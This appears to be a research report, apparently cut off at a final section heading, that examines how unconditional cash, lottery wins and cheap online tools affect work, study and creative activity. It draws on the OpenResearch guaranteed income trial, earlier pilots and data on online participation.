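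The effect on starting a business was similar across income groups and, in relative terms, smallest among the poorest quarter of winners. This suggests that a lack of money was not the main thing that kept people from starting businesses. The economists think that many of the new owners accepted a lower income because they enjoyed working for themselves. A potter who sells a few bowls a month and someone who drives a taxi when they feel like it would both fit this description, and tax records do not distinguish between them. Work that earns little profit can still be worthwhile to the person who does it.

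Swedish winners did not show even this small rise. Their income from self-employment fell by 7.7 percent after a prize of a million kronor, proportionally more than their wages did. This surprised Cesarini and colleagues, because several earlier studies had found that people who came into money were more likely to work for themselves. Some of those studies used inheritances, and the American economists give a reason to distrust them. Earlier researchers had found that future heirs were already more likely to start a business before they received anything, so heirs must differ from other people in some way unrelated to the money.

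Winners could also use their security to find work they liked better. In the United States, they changed employers no more often than before, but those who moved were more likely to go to a firm that paid less on average. An extra $10,000 a year raised the chance of such a move by about two percentage points, or 10 percent, and lowered the chance of moving to a better-paying firm by about as much. This suggests that some winners gave up pay for easier hours or more pleasant work, as Yang's campaign predicted for a UBI. Swedish winners changed employer, occupation or industry no more often than other players.

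Evidence on education is thinner, and the best of it concerns the winners' children. *Parental Resources and College Attendance* (Bulman, Fairlie and colleagues, 2021) followed more than a million American children whose parents had won a state lottery. Prizes below $100,000 had almost no effect on whether the children went to college, while prizes far above the cost of a degree had a much larger effect. The effect was smaller in poorer families.

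Tax records also cannot show how winners spent the hours they no longer worked. If a winner worked six fewer hours a week to write a novel and earned nothing from it, her tax records would look the same as if she had spent the time watching television.

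## How many people make things online

Some supporters of a UBI accept that most people would spend extra time on leisure, but think a productive minority would create enough to make up for it. Russell hoped for a minority of at least 1 percent. On the *Freakonomics* podcast in April 2016, Altman said that maybe 90 percent of people would smoke pot and play video games, but "if 10% of the people go create ...", the country would still come out well ahead. His "maybe" suggests that he meant the figures as an illustration rather than a forecast. The quotation appears in Slashdot's *VC, Entrepreneur Says Basic Income Would Work*.

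How much the tenth person would have to create depends on how much less the other nine work. Grants of $12,000 a year to ten people cost $120,000, but that money only moves from taxpayers to recipients. Leaving aside any harm done by the tax, the economy loses what people would have produced in the hours they no longer work. If everyone earns $20 an hour and produces about as much as they earn, nine people's lost output comes to:

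| How the nine respond to the grant | Lost output a year |
|---|---|
| Each works 1.35 fewer hours a week, as in the OpenResearch trial | about $12,600 |
| Each earns $6,000 less a year, as the American lottery results imply | $54,000 |
| Each leaves a full-time job to play games | about $374,000 |

In the first case, a modestly successful business could cover the loss. In the last case, which is closest to what Altman described, the tenth person would have to produce as much as nine full-time workers on top of their own usual output. The required output is a little lower because the nine enjoy their free time, but many people who try to create a new product fail, so the successes also have to make up for the failures.

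Supporters can reply that creators keep only a small part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. One good invention could therefore make up for a lot of time spent gaming. But his estimate covers innovation across the whole economy, much of it by companies, so it is weak evidence about the value of novels or home-made videos.

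The internet gives some idea of how large the productive minority is, because it made publishing and many lessons almost free. If cost had been the main obstacle, most people online should by now be making or studying something.

### Shirky's cognitive surplus

Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University, made the best-known argument that a small shift in how people use their free time could have a very large effect. He set it out in a talk, *Gin, Television, and Cognitive Surplus* (Shirky, 2008), and expanded it in his 2010 book *Cognitive Surplus*. A television producer had asked him where people found the time to edit Wikipedia. He answered that it came from the free time that people in rich countries had gained since the Second World War and had mostly spent watching television. He called this time the cognitive surplus. He thought people had always liked to produce and share as well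 as consume, but television only let them consume.

Shirky and Martin Wattenberg of IBM estimated that Wikipedia, in every language, had taken about 98 million hours of thought. Americans watched about 200 billion hours of television a year, enough for some 2,000 Wikipedias. Internet users worldwide watched about a trillion hours a year. If they spent 1 percent of that time making and sharing things instead, it would come to ten billion hours, or about 100 Wikipedias a year.

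The Wikipedia figure was a rough guess, but it holds up fairly well. In 2013 the researchers Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker estimated from the timing of edits that people had spent about 100 million hours working on Wikipedia by 2012.

The television figure is now higher. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population*, Americans aged 15 and over watched an average of 2.61 hours a day in 2025, or about 953 hours a year. That age group has roughly 280 million people, so the total is about 267 billion hours, or 2,700 Wikipedias at 98 million hours each. About 103,000 Americans together watch 98 million hours of television in a year.

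One percent of American viewing would be 2.7 billion hours a year, enough for 27 Wikipedias. Shared equally, that is only 94 seconds a day per person, which is too short to write anything useful. But about five million people, less than 2 percent of the age group, could supply those hours by giving ten hours a week each. Shirky's calculation therefore supports the case for a productive minority much better than the claim that most people would create.

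Something like his shift has since happened. Americans watch about 11 minutes less television a day than in 2015, which adds up to roughly 200 Wikipedias a year. But time spent on games and leisure computer use grew by about as much, and games took up 24 of the 37 minutes a day in that category in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The other 13 minutes covered everything from social media to editing photographs. Even if people had spent all 13 minutes making things, that would have been about half the time they spent on games.

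Nieman Lab's *I have found the cognitive surplus, and it hates pigs* (2010) had already made this point with the mobile game *Angry Birds*. People were playing it for 200 million minutes a day, so every 29 days they spent as much time on it as had gone into creating Wikipedia.

Shirky would not have counted all of that time as wasted. He defended people who pretend to be elves in the online game *World of Warcraft*, saying "at least they're doing something". Under this report's definitions, though, playing a game is leisure consumption, however active it is.

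The writer Nicholas Carr objected that people had made plenty of things before the web. In *Gilligan’s web*, published on Rough Type, he recalled friends from those years who made 8-millimetre films, played in bands, wrote poems and built model railways. Shirky replied in the comments that, apart from work, sleep and meals, no activity had ever taken up as much time as television. Both can be right, since a few people can make a lot while most people watch. Caulfield (2011), in *Cognitive surplus watch*, agreed with Carr that there was little evidence that the hours spent on Wikipedia came out of a surplus. If editors had otherwise been writing letters or running a local history society, the web changed what they made but did not increase the number of people making things.

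### Who makes the content

On most websites a small share of users makes most of the content, a pattern known as participation inequality. In 2006 the web usability expert Jakob Nielsen summed it up as the 90-9-1 rule, in which 90 percent of users only read or watch, 9 percent contribute occasionally and 1 percent make most of the content. It is a rule of thumb, and the real shares vary from site to site.

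Estimates of how many people make things online also depend on who is counted. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, found that most people who comment do so only once or twice. It leaves out readers who never comment, so it probably understates how unequal participation is. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt similarly counted only people who had edited Wikipedia in their study of its first ten years. Surveys of account holders, by contrast, include people who never post.

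| Site and date | People counted | Most active group | Share of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2001–10 | Editors | Top 1% | About 77% |
| TikTok, 2024 | American adults with an account | Top 25% | 98% of public videos |
| Reddit, 2021 | People who commented that month | Top 20% | 84% of comments |
| Reddit, five communities over two weeks | People who posted or commented | Top 1% | 13.5% |

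The TikTok figure comes from the Pew Research Center, and the first Reddit figure comes from *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), which compared Reddit with a site where AI agents post.

Participation on Reddit looks much less equal once people who only read it are counted. Machado and colleagues counted about ten million commenters in an average month of 2021, about half of whom wrote a single comment. Reddit had reported 430 million monthly users in 2019, so about one user in 40 commented. The share of users who contribute to Wikipedia is far smaller. The English edition has over 100,000 registered editors in a typical month, while people read it on hundreds of millions of devices.

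On TikTok, many more people have posted at least once. Pew found that about half of the American adults who use the site had posted a video. One-third of adults used it, so about one adult in six had posted. The most active quarter of these users, about 8 percent of American adults, made nearly all the public videos. But according to Marketing Brew's *A minority of TikTok users are responsible for most of the platform’s content* (2024), seven public videos were enough to be in that quarter. Someone could post that many in one day, so only some of this group posted regularly.

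YouTube does not publish a list of its channels, so Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026), in *TubeCensus*, searched old copies of its pages in the Internet Archive. They found at least 106 million channels up to the end of 2023, averaging about 46 videos each. These channels account for only 30 to 36 percent of YouTube's videos, so the total number of channels is probably in the hundreds of millions. A lot of people have therefore made something, even though one person can run several channels and some channels have hardly any videos.

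People also post a huge amount each day. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, found a way to collect nearly every post from a chosen period. They estimated that people posted 269 million times on 10 April 2024, including posts they later deleted or made private. TikTok had labelled only 0.5 percent of the posts as AI-generated, although some AI content had no label.

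### How many people watch it

Most of this output reaches very few people. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst sampled about 10,000 YouTube videos by trying random video addresses until they hit real ones. This avoided the bias of YouTube's search and recommendations towards popular videos. Only 13 percent of the videos had more than 1,000 views and 4.9 percent had none, the team reported in the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). Just sixteen videos received more than half of all the views in the sample. The median video had 41 views, according to informitv's *YouTube claims to be the new television* (2025). Zheng, Keeney and colleagues reported in *TubeStats and TokStats* (2026) that, in a later sample, a video with 150 views had more views than about two-thirds of all videos.

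Short videos show the same pattern. In *Shorter Is Different*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 248 million videos posted over two weeks on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. More than a third got ten views or fewer in their first week, while the top 0.1 percent got 58.8 percent of all views. Ordinary creators had a better chance of making a hit on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, a Chinese site with longer videos. Views on Kuaishou varied more between videos by the same person, so success depended less on already being popular.

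The TikTok sample also allows a rough comparison of the time spent making and watching videos. The average video was 20.7 seconds long and had about 2,500 views, although the most common number of views was around 100. If everyone watched to the end, the average video would be watched for about 14 and a half hours in total. People would spend more time making videos than watching them only if the average video took longer than that to make. Even if viewers watched only a quarter of each video, the average one would have to take more than three and a half hours to make, which seems unlikely for a 20-second clip.

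Zheng and colleagues note that many uploaders do not seem to want a wide audience, so a low view count does not always mean that a video failed. The Massachusetts team found homework, class lectures, recorded meetings and barely audible clips of ceremonies. When they sorted some of the videos by hand, nearly 30 percent were about video games, often friends playing together. A video of a grandmother's birthday with 12 views may have reached everyone it was for. Such a video is also a weak example of the creative work that supporters of a UBI have in mind, so the number of uploads overstates how many people make art.

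### Free courses

Learning online became nearly free around 2012, when universities began to offer massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join. Class Central, a website that lists them, counted about 220 million learners by the end of 2021, not including China. Many people want to learn, but few finish the courses. Katy Jordan, an education researcher, reported in 2015 that the median completion rate across a wide range of courses was 12.6 percent of those who enrolled.

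Completion rates were lower still at Harvard and MIT, the two universities that did most to popularise the courses. In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that only about 3 percent of participants in those universities' courses completed one in 2017–18, and that the rate had not improved since the courses began. Among people who had paid for a certificate, 46 percent finished. Paying may have strengthened their resolve, or people who were already determined may have been more willing to pay. A UBI would make the fee easier to afford but would not make people determined to finish.

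Most people who took free online courses were already well educated. A 2013 survey of people taking the University of Pennsylvania's courses found that more than 80 percent had a degree. John Hansen and Reich later found that Americans who joined Harvard and MIT courses tended to live in richer and better-educated areas than average, and that more advantaged students were also more likely to earn a certificate. These findings fit Russell's view that using leisure well takes education.

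Defenders of MOOCs argue that completion is the wrong measure, because someone who joins a statistics course to understand one method can learn it from two lectures and still be recorded as a dropout. In 2014, Reich compared what people in nine Harvard courses said they intended to do with what they did. Of those who meant to finish, 22 percent earned a certificate, compared with 6 percent of those who only meant to browse. So intentions explain part of the low completion rate, but almost four in five people who planned to finish did not. This is also a reason to discount survey answers in which people say they would study if they had a basic income.

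Course records miss other kinds of learning too. In 2018 about half of American YouTube users told Pew that the site was very important for learning how to do things they had not done before. Watching how-to videos is probably the most common form of self-education online. People often do it for unpaid work at home, such as fixing a washing machine, and it usually takes minutes.

### What internet use replaced

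The economist Scott Wallsten used American time diaries from 2003 to 2011 to see what people did less of when they spent more time online. For every ten extra minutes of online leisure, people spent about three minutes less on other leisure, and half of that came from television and video. They also worked nearly three minutes less, slept about one minute less and spent about half a minute less on education. These are correlations, and people with less work may have more time to go online, but they give no sign that online leisure led people to study more.

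A randomised experiment provides stronger evidence. In the autumn of 2018, Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid some American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and compared them with others who kept using the site. Deactivating freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and did not move to other social media. The experiment freed leisure time, not working time, so it cannot show what people would do with a free weekday. It does suggest that spending less time on social media would not by itself lead many people to make things.

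Fast internet's effect on clubs and civic life is less clear. In Britain, broadband slows with distance from the local telephone exchange, so Andrea Geraci and colleagues compared homes at different distances and found that fast internet reduced civic and political participation. Stefan Bauernschuster and colleagues relied on a similar quirk of the telephone network in eastern Germany and found no harm to social life, and some gains for children.

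### Broadband and new businesses

The internet also lowered the cost of starting a business, since a website can replace a shop. The evidence here favours the optimists more. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen compared places in Africa that were connected to new undersea cables with places that were not, and found that fast internet raised employment, in some countries partly because more firms opened. Research on rural America also finds higher start-up rates where broadband is better, although this may be partly because fast connections go first to places that are already growing.

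Across the United States, however, start-ups declined as the internet spread. Ryan Decker and colleagues reported that new firms fell from about 12 percent of all firms in the late 1980s to below 8 percent after the 2008 recession. The internet may have slowed this decline, but it also helped large companies reach customers who had once bought from small ones. Broadband brings a new business customers and lowers its costs, and a UBI would do less of both.

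### Would a productive minority be enough?

The case for a productive minority depends on extra work being valuable even if most of it goes unseen. Suppose song quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of 1,000 songs would score about 149, and the best of 2,000 about 152. Listeners have limited time and mostly want the best songs, so doubling the number of songs would make them only slightly better off.

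The gain could be much larger if nobody can tell in advance which songs people will like. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel examined this in 2018. Digital technology had tripled the number of new recordings between 2000 and 2008. If record companies could have predicted hits, the extra songs would have been the ones they had rightly turned down, and listeners would have gained little. But companies predict badly, so some of the extra songs became favourites, and finding those meant also releasing thousands that nobody plays. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that the extra songs were worth nearly 20 times as much to consumers as easier access to obscure songs that already existed.

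More hours also seem to produce more good work, at least for people who are already good at it. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that creators' best work tends to come when they produce the most, and that the share of their attempts that succeed stays roughly constant over a career. An extra year of writing would then give a novelist more chances to write a good book, but wouldn't make each attempt better. Simonton mostly studied eminent people, and they may work hardest when they already have good ideas, so this pattern may not apply to someone writing a first novel on a basic income.

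Altman's tenth would also have to include people who would not have created anything without a UBI, because the policy should get credit only for what it adds. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia without one, and most people who post videos earn nothing from them.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, ten spend five hours a week making things, 50 hours in all. A grant frees 1.35 hours a week for each person, as in the OpenResearch trial. If the ten makers spend all of that time making things, they add 13.5 hours. If the other ninety spend 2 percent of theirs on creative hobbies, as Americans did with the work time they lost in the recession, they add 2.4. Total making time rises by about a third, mostly because of people who already made things. With six free hours each, closer to the lottery results, it would more than double. These estimates are generous, because makers would also spend some of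 their free time on other things, such as television.

Whether makers would use extra time to make more depends on whether they are short of time now. Thorsten Ruprechter and colleagues studied 223 million Wikipedia edits across twelve languages and found that during the 2020 lockdowns, contributions to the English edition rose to more than 20 percent above the expected level and more newcomers joined. Michael Kummer and two colleagues found that editing also increased in European countries where unemployment rose after 2008. Some people seem to make more when they have more time, although lockdown also removed most of the alternatives and created a sudden demand for information about the virus. An edit can take a few minutes, so these results are better evidence about small contributions than about films or companies, which can take years.

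## What recipients of unconditional cash did with their time

Tax records show how much less lottery winners earned, but not what they did instead. In trials of unconditional cash, researchers can ask recipients how they spend their days and compare their answers with those of similar people who did not get the money. The most detailed record comes from the trial that grew out of Altman's question about video games.

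### The OpenResearch trial

From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received an unconditional $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. OpenResearch, a non-profit that began as part of Y Combinator, ran the study. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to Baggott. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the effects on work and time in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026).

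Participants were between 21 and 40 and had household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the grant raised it by 40 percent. About two-thirds of participants were women, 57 percent had children at home, 58 percent had a job and 20 percent had a bachelor's degree. The organisers left out people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because they might have lost that support by taking the grant.

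Most participants joined after receiving a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. Everyone got $50 a month at first, and the researchers later chose one in three at random to get $1,000. People who lost interest early therefore tended to drop out before anyone knew who would get the larger sum. The $50 also gave the control group a reason to keep answering questions, and 96 percent of participants took part in the last main interview, after about two and a half years.

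The researchers measured how participants spent their time with a phone app that showed a blank 24-hour calendar. On one random weekday and one random weekend day a month, participants filled it in by dragging activities into 15-minute slots, for $5 a diary. From May 2021 they did this in seven months of the year. Unlike the American Time Use Survey, the app covered many days for each person and let people record two activities at once, such as cooking and watching television. In separate surveys, the researchers also asked how many hours people spent on each of a list of activities, and those answers could add up to more than the hours in a week.

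The researchers gave the last year of the trial the most weight in their averages because the pandemic had disrupted the first year and effects might build up slowly.

### How much less people worked

Recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, who averaged 30.3 hours when people without jobs count as zero. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 2.5 hours. The share of recipients with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the control group. The estimated loss of income grew from $1,500 a year in the first release of the results in 2024 to $1,800, about 5 percent of income, in the 2026 version. The estimate for hours was the same in both.

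Partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did, so the two together worked 2.5 fewer hours a week. Households earned about 28 cents less for each dollar of the grant.

Vivalt and colleagues found that most of the average reduction in work came from people who had no job at all. In the surveys, the share of recipients with a job was 2.3 points lower than in the control group, and people with jobs worked about 40 hours a week. The difference in employment would therefore account for about 0.9 of the 1.3 hours a week. Among 100 recipients, roughly two would have had whole weeks free, and the other 98 would have noticed little change. Some of the free time came from longer gaps between jobs, which averaged 7.8 months in the control group and 0.8 months more among recipients.

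Fromm expected people with a guaranteed income to tire of idleness within a month or two. In this trial, the reduction in work grew over the three years, although it may have started to shrink near the end, when recipients looked harder for jobs. This is only weak evidence against Fromm, since few recipients stopped working and the grant was too small for most to live on.

### Twelve minutes a day

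The table shows how recipients' diaries differed from the control group's. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Activity | Change in minutes a day | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | −9.2 | −19.5 to +1.0 |
| Other ways of earning money | −2.7 | −4.8 to −0.5 |
| Social leisure | +7.4 | −0.3 to +15.0 |
| Solitary leisure | +5.2 | −1.5 to +11.8 |
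| Self-improvement | +0.1 | −4.3 to +4.5 |
| Community engagement | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.6 |
| Exercise | −0.2 | −1.9 to +1.5 |
| Home production | +3.6 | −3.1 to +10.3 |
| Child care | −4.0 | −12.5 to +4.5 |
| Caring for others | −1.3 | −3.6 to +1.0 |
| Time with others | +1.8 | −10.4 to +13.9 |
| Self-care | +1.3 | −1.2 to +3.8 |
| Sleep | −7.3 | −15.1 to +0.5 |
| Travel other than commuting | +5.3 | +2.1 to +8.4 |
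| Job search | −0.3 | −2.3 to +1.7 |
| Other activities | +5.9 | +0.8 to +11.0 |

Recipients spent about 12 fewer minutes a day earning money and about 12 more on leisure. The average American already has more than five hours of leisure a day, so 12 minutes would add about 4 percent. Time spent on self-improvement, the category closest to learning, hardly changed.

With 16 categories of time use, chance alone will often make one appear to change, so the researchers applied a stricter test that accounts for this. Only the rise in travel passed. Leisure is the best guess for where the time went, because its two categories together had the largest increase, but the diary data are also consistent with a much smaller one.

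The separate surveys do not show the same rise in leisure. Recipients reported working 1.5 fewer hours a week than the control group, but they also reported 26 minutes less recreation and about the same amount of entertainment and time with friends. Time spent on hobbies, reading and education also stayed about the same, and volunteering rose by nine minutes a year. People may be bad at estimating their hours from memory, so the diaries are probably more accurate on leisure.

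Both the diaries and the surveys show that recipients did not study much more. The highest plausible increase is about half an hour a week of self-improvement in the diaries and about 26 minutes a week of education in the surveys. Either would be enough for a short course once a year. Based on the surveys, time spent on hobbies is also unlikely to have risen by more than about a quarter of an hour a week.

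More than 90 users of a forecasting site for social science predicted the trial's results before they came out. Their median forecasts were 4.7 extra hours a week of social leisure and 2.9 of solitary leisure. In the trial's last year, the increases were 0.8 and 0.5. The forecasters also expected college enrolment to rise by 3.5 percentage points, but it rose by 0.2.

### Did younger recipients study more?

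The researchers tracked education using records that covered 97 percent of American colleges and similar institutions, rather than participants' memories. About 15 percent of the control group enrolled in a programme at one of these institutions during the trial. The share was about one percentage point higher among recipients, a difference that could easily be chance, and recipients were no more likely to complete a degree.

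The researchers had planned to look at younger people separately because they have more years to benefit from a degree. Each week, recipients who were under 30 at the start worked 2.2 fewer hours than the control group and spent about 35 more minutes on school. If both estimates are right, they spent about a quarter of their freed time on study, far more than the 5 percent of lost work time that Americans spent on education during the recession.

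However, recipients aged 30 and over spent 28 fewer minutes a week on school. It is hard to see why a grant would make them study less, so chance may explain much of both results. Neither result passes the stricter test. Vivalt and colleagues consider it plausible that younger recipients worked less in order to study, but call the evidence only suggestive.

Better evidence may come later, because the researchers asked participants for permission to follow their official records for 30 years. Those records could still include a degree that someone started in the last year of payments.

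Recipients' wages and job quality were about the same as the control group's, and the researchers could rule out a wage increase of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were hardly more likely to do it. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the third.

### Later papers on families

Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients with children spent more money on them, but that researchers found no substantial improvement in the children's education. The diaries showed no increase in child care, and twelve extra minutes a day may be too little to change much at home.

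In *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) studied couples and other household members and found little change in who did the work at home. Other household members seemed to gain more in education and health when the recipient was a woman, but the estimates were imprecise.

### The many small American pilots

Supporters of guaranteed income often cite a much larger group of American pilots, most of them small. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute counted at least 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty of the pilots chose recipients at random and published results on employment. In those thirty, the share of people with jobs rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

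This apparent conflict with the OpenResearch result may be due to the small size of most of the trials. Only four of the 30 paid 500 or more people. In a trial with 100 recipients and 100 controls, where about 60 percent of people work, chance alone would often produce a seven-point gap in employment between the groups, in either direction. The OpenResearch estimate, from 1,000 recipients, is about four times as precise, so it deserves more weight than any one of the small trials. The small trials also usually paid less or for a shorter time.

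The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, claims in its memo *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment. The memo draws on more than 40 pilots, some without random assignment, and on participants' own accounts. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programmes.

A rise like this can be misleading without a control group, as the OpenResearch trial shows. The share of recipients with a job rose from about 58 percent when they joined, between late 2019 and late 2020, to about 72 percent during the trial. But the control group rose from about 59 to 74 percent, probably in part because the economy recovered from the pandemic, so the grant seems to have slightly reduced employment.

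In the San Francisco Bay Area, recent pilots with funding from Google paid people about $1,300 a month for a year. Eli Tan, one of the *New York Times* reporters who followed some of the recipients, described a toddler's mother who was enrolled in community college while supporting her own mother and sister, who had moved in after a death in the family (Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026)). Tan also remembered a first birthday party at an amusement park and dinners where people could order whatever they wanted. He said such things do not show up in economic data, which is probably true, but a few stories cannot show how many recipients went to college because of the money.

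### Trials with other designs

Several older or foreign programmes differ from the OpenResearch trial in ways that help to interpret it.

| Programme | Payment | Who received it | Change in work | Change in study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for three years | 107 adults living alone | No clear fall; about 40 hours a week, like the control group | Enrolment up slightly |
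| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for two years | 2,000 unemployed people | About six more days a year | Not a main outcome |
| US negative income tax, 1968–82 | A top-up that shrank as earnings rose, mostly for three to five years | Several thousand poor families | Two to four fewer weeks a year | More teenagers stayed in school at some sites |
| Eastern Cherokee dividend, from 1996 | About $4,000 a year for each adult, with no end date | All members of the tribe | No clear fall among parents | About one more year for the poorest children |

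The German trial, Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, is the closest to OpenResearch's in length and amount, but its recipients were better off. They lived alone, were aged 21 to 40 and had ordinary incomes. They showed no clear reduction in work, averaging about 40 hours a week like the control group, but they reported sleeping more and spending more time with friends and family. American recipients seem to have slept slightly less. The German group had only 107 people, so its small rise in study is as uncertain as the one among young Americans. In both trials, most recipients kept their jobs, and few seem to have taken up study because of the money.

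Finland's experiment mostly measured the effect of removing conditions from unemployment benefits. Kela, the state benefits agency, randomly chose 2,000 people on basic unemployment benefit and paid them €560 a month, roughly what they were already getting. They no longer had to look for a job and could keep the money if they found one, but they were not much richer unless they started working. In the second year, recipients worked about 78 days, six more than the control group. The difference is hard to attribute to the basic income because the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people that year.

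Finnish recipients were also more satisfied with their lives, though fewer than a third answered the survey. In interviews, some said they had done voluntary work or looked after relatives. The researchers did not collect time diaries, so it is unclear how common this was. The experiment does suggest that unemployed people do not give up on work just because nobody checks whether they are looking for it.

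### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1982 the American government tested Friedman's negative income tax on poor families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rural Iowa and North Carolina, Gary in Indiana, and Seattle and Denver. Families were guaranteed a minimum income, and their payments shrank as they earned more. The reduction discouraged work in the same way as a wage tax, so recipients had more reason to cut their hours than they would have had with a simple grant.

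The economist Philip Robins compared the four experiments in 1985 and found that husbands worked about two weeks less a year, wives and single mothers about three, and young people about four. For husbands, that is about 1.5 hours a week, assuming a 40-hour week, which is close to the OpenResearch result. The real reductions may have been smaller, because families had a reason to hide some of their earnings. Researchers compared the answers in Gary with official records and found that underreporting had exaggerated the reduction there.

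Some of the young people behind the large fall in hours were at school, so the fall does not clearly support the pessimists. Teenagers whose families received payments were more likely to stay in school in New Jersey and in Gary, where the gain was mainly among boys. These results were less consistent than the ones on hours, but they fit the pattern in the OpenResearch trial, where any gain in study was among the youngest recipients. A family payment can also help a teenager stay in school by replacing wages the family would otherwise need, which a grant to a 35-year-old cannot do.

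### The Cherokee dividend

The best evidence on children comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina. The tribe opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing part of the profits equally among its members, whatever their income or job. Payments averaged about $4,000 a year for each adult. They were unconditional, and recipients had no reason to expect them to stop, so in these respects they were more like a UBI than any pilot.

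Researchers were already following about 1,400 local children, Cherokee and non-Cherokee, for a mental health study that began in 1993. In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), Randall Akee and four colleagues compared Cherokee children who were still young when the payments began, and so spent more years in a richer household, with those who were nearly adults. They then compared the difference between these groups with the difference between the same age groups of non-Cherokee children, whose families got no payments, to remove the effect of any change that affected all local children.

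For the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year raised the children's schooling by about one year by age 21 and made them less likely to have committed a minor crime at 16 or 17. Parents did not clearly work less. Akee and his colleagues think better parenting explains much of the gain, based on what parents and children said about supervision and their relationships.

The tribe saved children's own shares for them and released the money at 18 to those who had finished high school, and at 21 to the others. That gave teenagers an incentive to graduate that a UBI would not. The casino also brought jobs to the area, though non-Cherokee neighbours could benefit from these too.

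The Cherokee result is the strongest for the optimists in any of these programmes, and it concerns people who grew up with the money. If a UBI affects learning most in childhood, a three-year trial of adults will miss most of that effect. The OpenResearch team found no such gains in children, but followed them for only three years. The Cherokee result concerns how long children stay in school, and it does not show that adults with more free time study or create more.

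### What short trials cannot show

None of the pilots was a universal payment for life, and each difference could change how people use their time.

The comparison with lottery winners suggested that short trials, whose payments end, understate how much a permanent UBI would increase free time. The experiments in Seattle and Denver support this. They promised some families three years of payments and others five, and Gary Burtless and David Greenberg reported in 1982 that men on the longer plan cut their work by more.

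The bias from the grant being temporary may be smaller than economic theory predicts. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that people who planned carefully for the long run would have saved about 90 percent of the OpenResearch grant and spent only about $95 more a month than the control group. Recipients saved almost none of it, so they did not act as if they were planning for it to end. They may still have been cautious about leaving a good job, because cutting spending later is much easier than finding another good job.

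The effect of the deadline on study is harder to predict. It could encourage someone to take a course while the money lasts, or discourage them from starting a four-year degree that would outlast the grant. A three-year trial is most likely to miss skills that take a decade to learn, such as playing the violin well.

**The payments are too small to live on.** At $1,000 a month, the typical OpenResearch recipient could work slightly less but could not easily stop. The trial therefore understates how many people would quit under a full UBI, and it shows little about what people would do with whole free weeks, the situation Russell and Fromm had in mind. The trials may not fairly test the optimists' view on this point, although people who lost their jobs in the recession spent little of their free time studying or making things.

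Money also does not remove every obstacle to study. According to OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study Executive Summary* (2024), cash alone cannot solve problems such as chronic illness or a lack of child care. A larger payment would cover more child care, but it could not provide a nursery in a town without one.

**Most recipients are poor and fairly young.** A trial of poor people probably understates how much work the whole country would give up. Richer Americans cut their earnings by more than poorer ones after a lottery win, and in the OpenResearch trial, households above the poverty line lost more income than those below it. However, recipients without a bachelor's degree cut their hours by 2.1 a week and graduates by only 0.2, which suggests the opposite.

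Low earners given cash may study less than others would, since among American men with jobs, the more educated spend more time on courses and less on television. But the OpenResearch trial excluded everyone over 40, and middle-aged and older people rarely study. A trial of all adults would probably find an even smaller increase in education.

The trials do not pay recipients' neighbours, so a recipient who takes a day off will find most friends at work. If everyone had a UBI, more friends would be free too, and social leisure would probably rise more than it did in the trials. The trials may also understate community activity, because clubs, choirs and evening classes might find enough members to open under a UBI. Attitudes to leaving a job could change too, since leaving is easier when other people are doing the same.

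Universal payments could also support employment, because people spend the money in local shops, which then need staff. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue since 1982, worth $1,606 in 2019. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the share of people with jobs did not fall, while part-time work rose. They think extra spending may have offset some people's wish to work less. A pilot that pays one household in a thousand cannot create this extra demand, so it could overstate the job losses from a universal payment. But the dividend is small, and a full UBI might reduce work by more than the extra spending could replace.

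Donors or the government funded these trials, so recipients did not pay higher taxes to fund them. If a tax on wages funded a national UBI, people would work less than the trials suggest, as in the first section's example.

A wage tax would also affect what recipients did with their time. Under the 32 percent tax in that example, a course that raised someone's salary by $10,000 would be worth only $6,800 a year to them, and a new business would also keep less of its income. The tax would not reduce the pleasure of watching a film or painting for fun. In this respect, the trials probably overstate how much a UBI would help career training and understate the extra leisure. Taxes on company profits or capital gains would cause less of this problem for employees but could still discourage people from building companies.

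## Whether a secure income leads to more businesses and more art

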